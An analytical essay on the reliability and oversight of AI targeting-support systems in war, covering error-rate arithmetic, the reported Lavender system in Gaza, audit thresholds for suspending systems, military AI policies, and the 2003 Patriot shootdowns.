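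He also compares the options within a single decision without accounting for how many decisions are made. One of his examples is the history of bombing. In the Second World War, half of American bombs fell within about 1,200 feet of the aim point. By 1991, half of laser-guided bombs fell within feet of it. But a commander who would never drop an unguided bomb beside a hospital may consider dropping a guided one. More accurate predictions can make each attack less harmful and still increase total harm if they lead commanders to approve more attacks.

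In his abstract, Chapa recommends better algorithms and more education for commanders, but in the essay itself he discusses education and systems that people can understand. Better algorithms make fewer errors, whereas understandable systems help only if people use the explanations to find errors. Participants in the experiment on AI advice described earlier didn't manage to do that.

Chapa argues that commanders can fire a laser-guided missile without understanding optics but need to learn something about how neural networks work to predict when the networks will fail. General knowledge would help commanders ask better questions, but they wouldn't learn from it that a particular detector mistakes ambulances for trucks. Chapa's comparison with bombs suggests that it would be more practical to give commanders records of when and how each system fails.

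### Error rates and total errors

A system can be more accurate than people and still make more mistakes if it nominates many more targets. For example, if people nominate 100 targets a week and 4% are wrong, they make 4 errors, while a system that nominates 1,000 and gets 2% wrong makes 20. These figures and the two alternatives in the last rows of the table are illustrative.

| | Nominations a week | Error rate | Wrong | Right |
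|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 4% | 4 | 96 |
| System | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 980 |
| People at the system's volume | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 960 |
| System at the people's volume | 100 | 2% | 2 | 98 |

A supporter of the system might compare its 20 errors with the 40 that people would make at the same volume, while a critic might compare them with the 4 that people actually make. The supporter's comparison is fairer if the force would have attacked all 1,000 targets without the software. If it would have attacked only 100, the critic's is fairer, because using the software led to 16 more errors. Commanders without a target list might also have shelled a whole district, and 20 errors could be an improvement on that.

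Both sides may overlook the last row. If the force used the system but kept to 100 nominations, it would make only 2 errors. It could nominate up to 200 targets a week without making more errors than people do now.

The longer list also contains 884 more correct targets, and destroying them might shorten the war and save lives. But forces usually attack their most important targets first, so each additional target tends to be worth less. One of +972 Magazine's sources called low-ranking fighters "garbage targets". If the first 100 targets provide most of the military advantage, attacking the other 900 adds comparatively little advantage and 16 more errors.

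Correct nominations can also lead to harm. If each attack on a correct target killed two bystanders on average, 100 attacks would kill 200 bystanders and 1,000 would kill 2,000. The sociologist Ori Schwarz, writing about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, argues for this reason that critics should look beyond errors and bias. He thinks AI could make mass killing seem legitimate even if the system made no errors.

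The human error rate is often the hardest figure to find. An Israeli officer told Schwarz that he had compared an AI system with intelligence officers and that the AI was right more often in most cases. He said that following the officers would have meant bombing more innocent people. This is a serious argument for the system, but others cannot judge it without the figures or a description of the test. The comparison also depends heavily on which humans take part, since an analyst with 50 cases to finish by evening will probably do worse than a team that spends a week on one.

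### Lavender

If six Israeli intelligence officers are right, the Israeli army measured the error rate of its Lavender system and then accepted it. The officers told +972 Magazine anonymously that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the list of potential targets contained about 37,000 people.

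About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Before bombing a suspected junior militant's home, they only had to check that the target was male, because the groups have no women in their military wings. This check, which B. said took him about 20 seconds, could catch a woman flagged by mistake but not a civilian man.

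An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000, but the real number could be quite different. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone gives a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. The analysts who checked the sample could be wrong too, and the rate probably rose whenever the army lowered the threshold. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 isn't an estimate of deaths.

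The officers' accounts also differ on timing. One said that mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If so, it would have barely overlapped with the unchecked use of the lists, which the army approved about two weeks into the war. Another officer said the army added everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking systems a few weeks later. How many people died because of Lavender's errors depends heavily on which account is right.

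One source said officers went ahead even when unsure about a person because "statistically it's fine". But whoever approved the whole list could foresee such errors, as commanders could before Minab.

Another source defended the policy by saying there was no time to investigate every junior militant. Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each, or 9,250 hours at 15 minutes each. A hundred analysts on eight-hour shifts could finish the longer reviews in about 12 days. Fifteen minutes might not be enough, and the army may not have had 100 analysts to spare, but it could also have reduced the number of reviews by attacking fewer people.

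The Israeli military denies the central claims. In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that the "system" is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said the database isn't a list of people its forces may attack, and that analysts must independently verify each target. It also said that it assesses the expected civilian harm for every strike, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

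The IDF's denial that it makes any such prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an AI centre in Israel's intelligence Unit 8200. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, he describes software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The two accounts of human review are partly about different things, since the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did.

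The lecture doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the results. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' account, and according to The Conversation, The Guardian's report relied on the same sources, so it doesn't confirm the account independently. Middle East Eye had earlier quoted an Israeli intelligence source as saying that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. RUSI's analysis concludes that outsiders can't settle the matter without full access to the military's systems.

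### Who bears the risk and who gains

In targeting, the attacker gets most of the benefit and people near the target bear most of the risk, whereas a patient who accepts a risky operation also stands to benefit from it. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the Israeli army bombed junior militants at home because they were easier to find there, and used unguided bombs because guided ones were expensive. Two sources said that officers could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If this is true, the army saved analysts' time and costly bombs by putting families and neighbours at greater risk.

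The IDF responds that Hamas creates much of this danger by operating among civilians. The officers partly agreed, but said the army routinely chose to bomb people in homes where no military activity was taking place. Supporters can also argue that the attacker's own civilians benefit if an attack prevents rocket fire, and that people on both sides benefit if the war ends sooner. These would be real benefits, but B. came to doubt them, and thought the killing would help Hamas recruit and make Israelis less safe in the long run.

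One test of whether a force treats risks to others fairly is whether it would accept the same error rate if the errors fell on its own side. An army would be very unlikely to use a system that wrongly marked its own soldiers as enemies in 10% of its nominations. It may have a special duty to its soldiers, which could justify somewhat more caution. It is much harder to see how that duty could justify checking a nomination for 15 minutes when a soldier is at risk but for 20 seconds when a stranger is.

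### Errors that fall on one group

Lavender's reported errors were systematic. The sources said it sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared an operative's name, and people who used a phone that had once belonged to an operative. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data for "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers.

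Suppose a system wrongly targets 20 people in a city of 100,000 adults. If the errors are random, each adult has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being targeted. If all 20 are among the city's 200 rescue workers, each worker has a 1 in 10 chance. The number of deaths may be the same in both cases, but the second concentrates the danger on a small group who may be able to escape it only by leaving their jobs. If they leave or die, fewer people will be there to dig others out of the rubble.

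A single systematic error can also affect many people. Schwarz cites a report that an Israeli AI system misread a list of high-school students taking an exam as potential militants. Officers noticed the mistake, which could have caused about 1,000 teenagers to be misidentified. A human analyst might make the same mistake, but a program can apply it to every name at once.

However, systematic errors are often easier to correct because they have a common cause. Developers can remove rescue workers from the training data, and staff can require separate evidence before nominating anyone who may be a rescue worker. Errors that follow no pattern can't be corrected in this way. A force that knows about a systematic error and leaves it in place is therefore more to blame than it would be for errors that follow no pattern.

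People have systematic biases too, including prejudice and a wish for revenge, so replacing the software with analysts wouldn't guarantee fairness. But analysts may disagree with one another, which gives a supervisor some chance of noticing the bias.

### Whether refusing a more accurate tool is wrong

If a tool would prevent deaths without causing greater harm elsewhere, a force that refuses to use it lets people die whom it could have saved. Chapa's argument supports this, since the duty to improve a commander's knowledge applies whether the uncertainty comes from software or from people. Meerveld and colleagues make the accusation in the title of their article *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023), which Nadibaidze and colleagues cite.

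Critics can reply that nobody has shown the tool to be more accurate for the task in question. That is a good reason to test it, and sometimes to wait, but not to refuse it permanently. Critics can also say that the force should hire more analysts. The force doesn't need the tool if it could hire them in time and they would catch as many errors. Otherwise, the people it might mistakenly attack in the meantime have a strong claim to whatever protection the tool offers.

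Holland Michel's objection about accountability is harder to answer with an error rate, because the relatives of someone killed in an attack may reasonably want to know who made the decision and why. But if a system would halve the number of wrongful deaths, it seems wrong to reject it only because the remaining deaths would be harder to explain. A force can keep people responsible for each attack while using the software to find their mistakes.

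The duty to use a more accurate tool is therefore fairly strong when the number of attacks stays the same. In the example, it would apply to a force that nominates 100 targets a week and uses the system to reduce its errors from 4 to 2. The duty gives much less support to a force that nominates 1,000, because that force has also chosen to attack more people. Its commanders would have to justify the 900 extra attacks separately, including the 16 additional errors and the bystanders killed in attacks on correct targets.

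The duty is strongest for software that can only flag or remove targets people have already proposed, such as a program that checks them against public listings of schools. If it wrongly flags or removes a target, the force loses time or a legitimate target. The program can still do harm if staff stop looking for schools themselves, so a force that adopts it would have to keep its existing checks.

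## Criteria for restricting, suspending or withdrawing a system

A system that is accurate enough to justify its use can cease to be so within a month if the enemy changes its vehicles or an engineer changes a threshold. A force therefore needs to decide in advance what would make it stop using the system, and whether it would stop completely or only for some tasks.

### Four possible responses

| Response | When it fits | What should happen before normal use resumes |
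|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | The problem affects a single case, such as a blurred image | Someone looks at that case again, and the system stays in use |
| Restrict the system | It fails at a known task, in a known place or in known conditions | Testers show that it now works in those conditions |
| Suspend the system | Errors have risen and nobody knows why, or users can no longer check outputs | Engineers find and repair the cause, and the system passes a test on new cases |
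| Withdraw the system | No repair or restriction makes its errors manageable | Nothing, because a rebuilt version counts as a new system |

Rejecting a single output is the least disruptive response, but it can leave a recurring error unnoticed. If analysts on three shifts each reject a "rocket launcher" label because they can see that the truck is carrying pipes, and none of them reports it, nobody learns that the detector keeps making this mistake. CSET compares the recording of AI incidents to the mishap reports that the US armed services file. Errors that analysts catch before an attack belong in such a record, because they are among the few that a unit can confirm.

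A restriction works when people know which conditions or functions a fault affects. The ICRC report notes that a tendency to misclassify one type of vehicle may not matter in places where nobody uses that type. A force can also switch off some functions and keep others. The ICRC is most cautious about tools that recommend actions or make predictions, so a unit might let a detector label trucks but not rank them as targets. CSET advises commanders to prepare their forces to adjust software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change, which could let a unit impose some restrictions without waiting for the developer.

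If nobody can say how far the fault extends, suspending the system is safer than restricting it. The suspension also has to cover other tools that use the system's output. The ICRC report describes a chain in which one tool identifies a threat, another plans a response and another chooses the weapon. If staff suspend only the tool that identifies threats, the planning tool may continue to use detections made before the suspension. Staff therefore need to recheck target nominations still waiting for approval.

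Withdrawing a system can make sense even when each restriction on it was reasonable. An analyst who has to remember that a detector is unreliable in snow, at night, near the river and with buses will eventually forget one of these.

### A test for uncertainty that users can't account for

The four conditions that users need to take uncertainty into account can also serve as a test of whether to keep using a system. They match the ICRC's call for users to be able to understand, cross-check and disregard outputs, and Holland Michel's argument in Just Security that soldiers should always have the capacity to make the right decision, whatever the system tells them to do. The test is a synthesis of these sources and not an existing standard:

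- Can users name the relevant ways in which the system fails?
- Can they detect such a failure in time?
- Can they check the output independently?
- Can they refuse to act on it?

Each "no" calls for a remedy. If no remedy works, the force should stop using the system for that task.

When users can't name the relevant failures, the usual remedy is to give them the test results and limit the system to the conditions tested. Which failures are relevant depends on the task. A damage model that ignores secondary explosions may be acceptable for a strike on one person in open country, but not for a strike on a bomb factory in a town. Users can never list every failure of a machine learning system, so requiring a complete list would rule out all such systems. A workable criterion is that users can name the known failures, with independent checks to catch others.

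Analysts can detect a failure in time only if it leaves a sign and they have a chance to look for it. If the screen hides the image behind a label, designers can show the image. If analysts have too little time, the unit can accept fewer nominations. Some failures, such as a lowered threshold for identifying fighters, leave no sign, so the unit needs to check every nomination independently instead of waiting for one that looks wrong.

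The ICRC's *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023) advises users to cross-check every output against multiple sources, but acknowledges that verifying an output's accuracy may at times be extremely difficult or even impossible. If so, users will sometimes be unable to follow the advice. When that happens, a unit can wait for another source or use the output only to decide where analysts should look. If it can do neither, it should stop using the system for that task.

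Users can refuse only if they have the authority and a workable alternative, so the remedies include changing orders, dropping target quotas and rehearsing the fallback procedure. But users can also misuse the freedom to refuse. The ICRC report describes staff who adjust a strike plan until the software's estimate of civilian harm falls. They may be trying in good faith to reduce the harm yet never ask whether the strike should take place at all. A sensible rule would let any user decline to attack on the basis of an output, but require a second person's agreement to override a warning about civilians.

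Suppose a detector confuses pipe trucks with rocket launchers. The analysts know this, can see the image and are free to reject the label. By day they can ask an observer near the road, but at night there is no observer. The unit could send one out at night, hold night-time nominations until morning or restrict the detector to daytime. If no observer can get there and the enemy moves its launchers only at night, these remedies fail. The unit should then stop using the detector to nominate launchers, but can still use it to direct a drone.

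People who set up a system shouldn't be the only ones to answer the four questions. The ICRC report cites research suggesting that operators may be less critical of a system's outputs when they set it up themselves. A unit can also check a "yes" answer by planting errors in an exercise and counting how many the analysts stop.

### Changes that should trigger a response

Some changes give users reason to doubt earlier test results before anyone has seen an error. One expert cited in the ICRC report recommended that users assess, each time a force deploys a system to a new environment, whether it will be as reliable as before or whether they need to adjust it or use it differently. Until users have made this assessment, the force could let the system suggest where to look but not nominate targets.

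Conditions can also change while a system stays in one place. The ICRC report's examples are an enemy tactic that makes an assumption false, a new cyberweapon that makes a data source less reliable, and changes in the population. If fighters stop using phones, a system that flags people who make frequent calls may mostly flag traders and taxi dispatchers.

A software update is a trigger because earlier audits don't cover the new version. A unit with eight months of good audits for version 4 has none for version 5. If a system updates itself every night, this trigger applies daily, so the force has to either freeze the version or audit the system continuously.

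Unexplained errors are a reason to suspend a system because nobody knows where else they occur. Errors with a known cause need a response too. Investigators of a strike in Raqqa, Syria, on 11 July 2015 noted that the method for estimating collateral damage left out secondary explosions. The same omission had contributed to the civilian deaths in Hawijah the month before. After Hawijah, a restriction could have barred staff from relying on the estimate alone for any site known or suspected to hold explosives.

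The answer to the user test can change from "yes" to "no" overnight if users lose an independent source, for example when an aid organisation leaves a town or bad weather grounds the only other drone. The restriction can end when the source returns.

If a faster pace brings a unit more target nominations than it can properly check, it should set aside those it can't. More automation may not solve the problem. The ICRC report cites a study of automatic target recognition in three field exercises and in Bosnia. The study found that the software tended to increase operators' workload because they lost the context they normally used to make decisions.

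If every small change led to a suspension, the system would hardly ever run, and staff would learn to avoid reporting them. A move to a new theatre, an update or the loss of a source justifies an immediate restriction, because the existing evidence no longer covers the situation. A rumour that the enemy has changed tactics might justify only an extra audit.

### Six errors in 100 audited outputs

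According to the ICRC report, operators may not notice a gradual change until it has caused harm. Regular audits can reveal it earlier.

Suppose a force accepted a detector because tests put its error rate at 2%. Every week, auditors check 100 randomly chosen outputs against a separate source, and one week they find 6 errors. If the true rate were still 2%, they would expect about 2 errors, and the chance of finding 6 or more would be:

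P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σ_{k=0}^{5} C(100, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(100−k) ≈ 1.5%

Here X is the number of errors in the audit, and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from 100. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Six wrong labels on trucks in one convoy may be a single mistake, so auditors should count them as one error or sample the outputs more widely.

The chance that the detector is still working normally also depends on how likely a fault was before the audit, so the result doesn't mean that this chance is 1.5%. Suppose the only possible fault raises the error rate to 6%. An audit of a detector with this fault would find 6 or more errors about 56% of the time. If the fault is present in one week out of 50, a count of 6 or more indicates a real fault only about 42% of the time. If the enemy has just changed its camouflage and a fault was as likely as not before the audit,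 the figure is about 97%. The same count therefore justifies a stronger response after one of the triggers.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the limit is 6 errors per audit, a detector with a constant error rate of 2% has a 1.5% chance of reaching it in any one audit, but about a 56% chance of reaching it at least once in 52 weekly audits. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but also delays the discovery of real faults.

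| Errors that trigger a response | Chance of a false alarm in one audit | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Chance that one audit detects a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 1.5% | 56% | 56% |
| 7 or more | 0.4% | 19% | 39% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 5% | 25% |

If the detector makes 1,000 nominations a week, a rise in its error rate from 2% to 6% adds 40 wrong nominations each week. With a limit of 6 errors, auditors would take 1.8 weeks on average to detect the rise, and the detector would make about 72 additional wrong nominations in that time. With a limit of 8, they would take about four weeks, and the detector would make about 160. The higher limit would avoid most of the false alarms but let through nearly 90 more wrong nominations.

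A force can make mistaken suspensions less likely by responding in two steps. If the weekly audit finds 6 errors, staff restrict the detector and audit 300 new outputs. If these contain 12 or more errors, staff suspend it. A detector whose error rate is still 2% has about a 1.9% chance of failing the larger audit, so the chance of a mistaken suspension in a year falls to about 1.5%. A detector with a 6% error rate fails the larger audit about 95% of the time. The larger audit takes 75 hours if each check takes 15 minutes, but false alarms would trigger it less than once a year on average.

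The force should fix these limits before it sees the results, because people's impressions of a system are unreliable. According to research cited in the ICRC report, operators who see a long run of correct outputs tend to dismiss the possibility that the next one is wrong, even if they know the error rate. After a single wrong output, they may disregard later ones that are probably right. A commander who needs targets may also argue that two of six errors were minor. The plan therefore has to specify what counts as an error, how many outputs to audit and what happens when the count reaches the limit. Medical researchers similarly plan interim checks of a clinical trial in advance and set stricter limits to allow for repeated looks at the data.

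Error counts don't measure how serious the errors are. If a detector nominates a working hospital as a command post, the unit should restrict the detector immediately, even if that was the only error in 1,000 outputs.

### Errors that nobody observes

Auditors can count an error only if someone finds out the truth, which after a strike often happens late or not at all. An image of rubble may show that the weapon destroyed the building, but not whether the building was a command post. The ICRC report notes that there are fewer "ground truths" in war than in civilian life, and that the gaps in intelligence are often filled with supposition.

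Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets that a system nominated, and 60 of them were wrong. The force later confirms 30% of the correct targets, because a burnt-out tank is easy to recognise, but discovers only 10% of the wrong ones. It then knows of 282 correct targets and 6 wrong ones, so the error rate appears to be about 2.1% (6 / 288) when it is actually 6%. If staff divide the 6 known errors by all 1,000 strikes, they get 0.6%, which is even more misleading.

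Auditors can avoid much of this problem by checking a random sample of nominations before the attack, when investigators can still photograph the building from the ground, call people nearby or watch who comes and goes. But crews will attack urgent targets before auditors can check them. A good audit result for planned targets is therefore weak evidence about urgent ones, which people may have checked least.

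The auditors also need sources good enough to reveal the errors. If they notice only half of the errors, a detector with a true error rate of 6% appears to have a rate of 3%. The chance that a weekly audit finds at least 6 errors then falls from 56% to about 8%. An audit that relies on the same outdated map as the detector could miss nearly all the errors caused by that map, however many outputs it covers.

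A record may also show no incidents because nobody reported them. The ICRC report suggests that operators who don't expect to be held accountable are probably worse at noticing a system's errors. A commander who hears of no problems should ask how many outputs anyone checked and how many rejections analysts recorded. If the answer to both is none, the record is not evidence that the system is accurate.

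Even an accurate record of a system's good performance may not settle whether its users acted lawfully. The ICRC report describes a hypothetical series of strikes that harm no civilians, carried out by people who trust the system only because it has performed well. It argues that if nobody in the chain of command sufficiently understands how the system works, the good results can't by themselves prove that those people met their legal obligations. The results would still be evidence about the system's accuracy, provided somebody had looked for civilian harm.

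### Proof of danger or proof of safety

Often the evidence won't show clearly whether a system is safe. If auditors find 3 errors in 100 of a detector's outputs, they can't conclude that its true error rate exceeds 2%, because a detector with a 2% error rate would make at least 3 errors about 32% of the time. They also can't rule out a rate of 7%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 7.6%. A force that requires proof of danger before stopping would continue to use the detector, while one that requires proof that the rate is below 5% would stop.

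The best argument for requiring proof of danger before suspending a system is that suspension can also cause harm. If analysts working alone would be wrong in 4% of cases, suspending a system that is wrong in 3% would increase the error rate. An opponent who knew that a certain error count triggers suspension could also plant decoys to force one. But if decoys raise the error count, they are also causing wrong nominations, so the force has good reason to restrict the system wherever the opponent uses decoys.

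Requiring proof of danger before restricting or withdrawing a system is a problem because the proof may never arrive. A force that seldom learns whom it killed by mistake could use a dangerous system for years without obtaining that proof. Meanwhile, people near the targets bear the risk, and the force holds most of the records that could reveal it.

Requiring proof of safety avoids this problem but can set a standard that even an acceptable system would rarely meet. To rule out an error rate above 2% with 95% confidence, auditors need about 150 outputs without an error. A detector with a true error rate of 2% has only about a 5% chance of passing this test, so the rule would nearly always stop a system that performs at the accepted rate. The force therefore needs a margin, and might accept a system at 2% but require regular evidence that the rate is below 5%.

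The burden of proof for keeping a system in use should depend on what a wrong output can cause and how likely someone is to notice it. If software only suggests where analysts should look, a force can reasonably keep using it until there is evidence of a problem, because a wrong suggestion mostly wastes time. If a system nominates people or buildings for attack, the force should have to show that it is safe enough, because its errors can kill people and may go unnoticed, and the law already requires attackers to verify targets. An exception may be justified when stopping would expose people to immediate danger, as it could for an air defence crew under missile attack, but the force would still need to look for a safer alternative.

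### Returning a system to use

A suspended system should have to pass a stricter test than one in normal use, because the force now has specific evidence against it. In the monitoring example, 12 errors in 300 outputs led to a suspension. Before returning the detector to use, the force could require no more than 8 errors in 300 new outputs, which would rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence. A repaired detector with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time, and one with a rate still at 6% would pass less than 1% of the time.

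The 300 outputs have to come from the conditions in which the detector failed. If it failed in snow, passing the test in summer shows only that it can return to use in summer.

The force also has to limit retests. A detector with a true rate of 4% has about a 15% chance of passing a single test, but about a 56% chance of passing at least one of five. Engineers should have to make and explain a repair before each retest. If they never find the cause of the failure, a good test result may justify restricted use, in which analysts check every output independently, but not full use, because the problem may recur in conditions that the test didn't include.

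Repairing the software may not be enough if the way people used it contributed to the failure. A force could require operators to retake, on the repaired version, the examinations that CSET recommends for lethal operations. This would also help with distrust left over from the earlier failure. In the ICRC report's example, someone ignores a correct warning that civilians may be present because earlier warnings were wrong. A unit could run the repaired system in exercises first, and allow it to nominate targets only after the analysts have shown they act on its correct warnings and catch its errors.

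## Who can withdraw a system, and what has happened in practice

An error limit works only if someone learns about the errors in time and has the authority to act on them. Most official policies on military AI require that people be able to switch a system off, but rarely name who should do it.

### Official rules on switching a system off

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, "Governable", requires designers to let people disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. It applies to all the department's AI, including tools used only for advice. But it governs only design, so a system with an off switch satisfies it even if nobody has orders to use the switch.

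The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that operators have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from the operator. If an autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, three senior officials usually have to approve it again, although the Deputy Secretary can waive this in urgent cases.

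These rules resemble the triggers for restricting a decision support system, but the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator, so it probably covers targeting software built into a weapon. It probably doesn't cover a separate platform such as Maven. Only the general principle would then apply to that platform, even when it helps choose the target for a missile that is subject to the detailed rules.

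The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts more weight on speed. Its goal is to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning a model that doesn't quite do what its users want. A month leaves little time to test a model for each task and theatre. The strategy is newer than the principles and the directive, so it is worth checking whether the department has amended them.

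The closest international equivalent is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls for safeguards against failure, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. Its definition of AI includes generating recommendations, and a Pentagon news article reprinted by Defense and Munitions confirms that the declaration covers decision support. The State Department described the declaration as "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. NATO's 2021 principles use nearly the same words about deactivation and are also a political commitment.

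Britain's policy is the most explicit about decision support. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers tools that develop courses of action and software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery. Its "must" clauses are compulsory for ministry staff, and its "should" clauses are recommendations. Risk owners, the people who answer for a system's risks, must judge throughout its life whether the evidence justifies the reliance placed on it. JSP 936 deliberately gives no scale of dependability, so risk owners decide how much evidence is enough. It recommends, but does not require, identifying alternative sources for an AI system's advice, although an independent check may be the only way to catch an error that the system reports with high confidence.

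JSP 936 is in many ways an "aiming point", according to its cover note, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the policy.

The UN has no treaty on military decision support. A General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, but set no conditions for switching a system off. Separate talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, so an agreement there might not cover tools that only support decisions.

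| Text | Trigger | Who decides | Binding? | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles (2020) | Unintended behaviour | Not named | Department policy | Yes |
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | An attack that can't stay within its limits | The operator, or the weapon's own software | Within the department | Only as part of a weapon |
| *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* | Unintended behaviour | Not named | No | Yes |
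| NATO principles (2021) | Unintended behaviour | Not named | Politically | Yes |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 (2024) | No scale; evidence must justify reliance | Risk owners judge the evidence | "Must" clauses, on ministry staff | Yes, by name |

Unintended behaviour is a poor trigger for withdrawing targeting software. A damage model that ignores secondary explosions is working as designed, and so is software that ranks a school as a naval base because the database lists it as one. The Israeli army reportedly knew Lavender's error rate and used the system anyway. A better trigger would be wrong outputs that users can't catch, whether or not anyone intended the behaviour that produced them.

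### Who can stop a system and what they know

If a detector starts to label ambulances as military trucks, an operator can reject a wrong label in seconds but may not know that other units have the same problem. The programme office, which manages the software, can switch the detector off for every unit but may not learn of the error unless operators report it.

| Who | What they can stop | What they are well placed to know | What they may not know |
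|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | One output or attack | Whether the label fits the image | Whether other units see the same error |
| Commander | Use within their command | Workload, staffing and local conditions | How developers trained the model |
| Programme office | A version or function in every unit | Test results and reported faults | What a strike actually hit |
| Minister | All use by the armed forces | The military and political stakes | Faults that staff don't report |
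| Legislature | Future funding | What the government discloses | Classified error rates and logs |
| Supplier | Updates, support and future sales | How it built the model and where tests failed | The targets and the results |

Operators usually see a fault first but have the least power over the system. A minister can stop all use of it but depends on reports that have passed through several offices. Commanders are probably the best people to order a quick suspension because they can see both the errors and the pressure on staff, although they also have a reason to keep using the system because they want the targets it produces.

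Legislators control funding but have little information. In March 2026, 46 Senate Democrats asked the Pentagon about the Minab strike, days before the larger group of House Democrats did. Later that month, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports could help legislators, although a supplier may never learn that a strike hit the wrong building.

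A sensible arrangement would make a system easier to stop than to restart. Any trained operator could halt a function when they see a serious error, but only someone outside the unit could turn it back on, after reviewing the evidence. Some of these halts would be mistakes, so the unit would need its fallback procedure ready. In air defence, a halt can lead to deaths, so the commander would need the power to turn the function back on immediately.

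### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary of May 2004, the battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the aircraft.

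The British investigators found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

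On 24 March, the pilot of a US F-16 made the opposite mistake, firing at a Patriot battery after the aircraft's instruments indicated that a hostile radar was tracking the plane. Nobody was hurt.

According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), after the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, a Patriot battery's screen showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. By Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they had to fire, but the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The target was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

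People decided to fire on the Tornado after the software mislabeled it, so that shootdown was a failure of decision support. In the second case, the standby rule was supposed to keep a person in control, but it depended on everyone understanding how two settings worked together.

Restricting automatic fire to ballistic missiles wouldn't have saved the F/A-18 either, because the software had classified it as one. A restriction by type of target is only as reliable as the system's ability to recognise that type. If the system misclassifies targets, the restriction has to be based on something else, such as a safe corridor for returning aircraft or confirmation from another radar.

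The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its inquiry in January 2005. The Board judged that Patriot had successfully engaged eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, or more than 4,500 for each missile. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

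The board blamed poor electronic identification and a lack of shared information about the airspace. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator involvement and control, which required changes to software, displays and training.

The United States kept Patriot in service, which was defensible because troops under missile attack had no equivalent replacement. But after Patriot shot down the Tornado, the case for stricter limits on its use was strong, because friendly aircraft were still flying and crews had just learned that the software could mistake one for a missile.

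### Central Command's response to Minab

After the Minab strike, CENTCOM added checks. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying a Bloomberg report in September 2026, describes stronger procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike and more use of open-source information about civilian activity. CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian.

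The best argument for this response is that the error began in an old database and the new checks might have caught it. Suspending Maven would have left the school on the target list, and analysts working without the software might have trusted the same entry.

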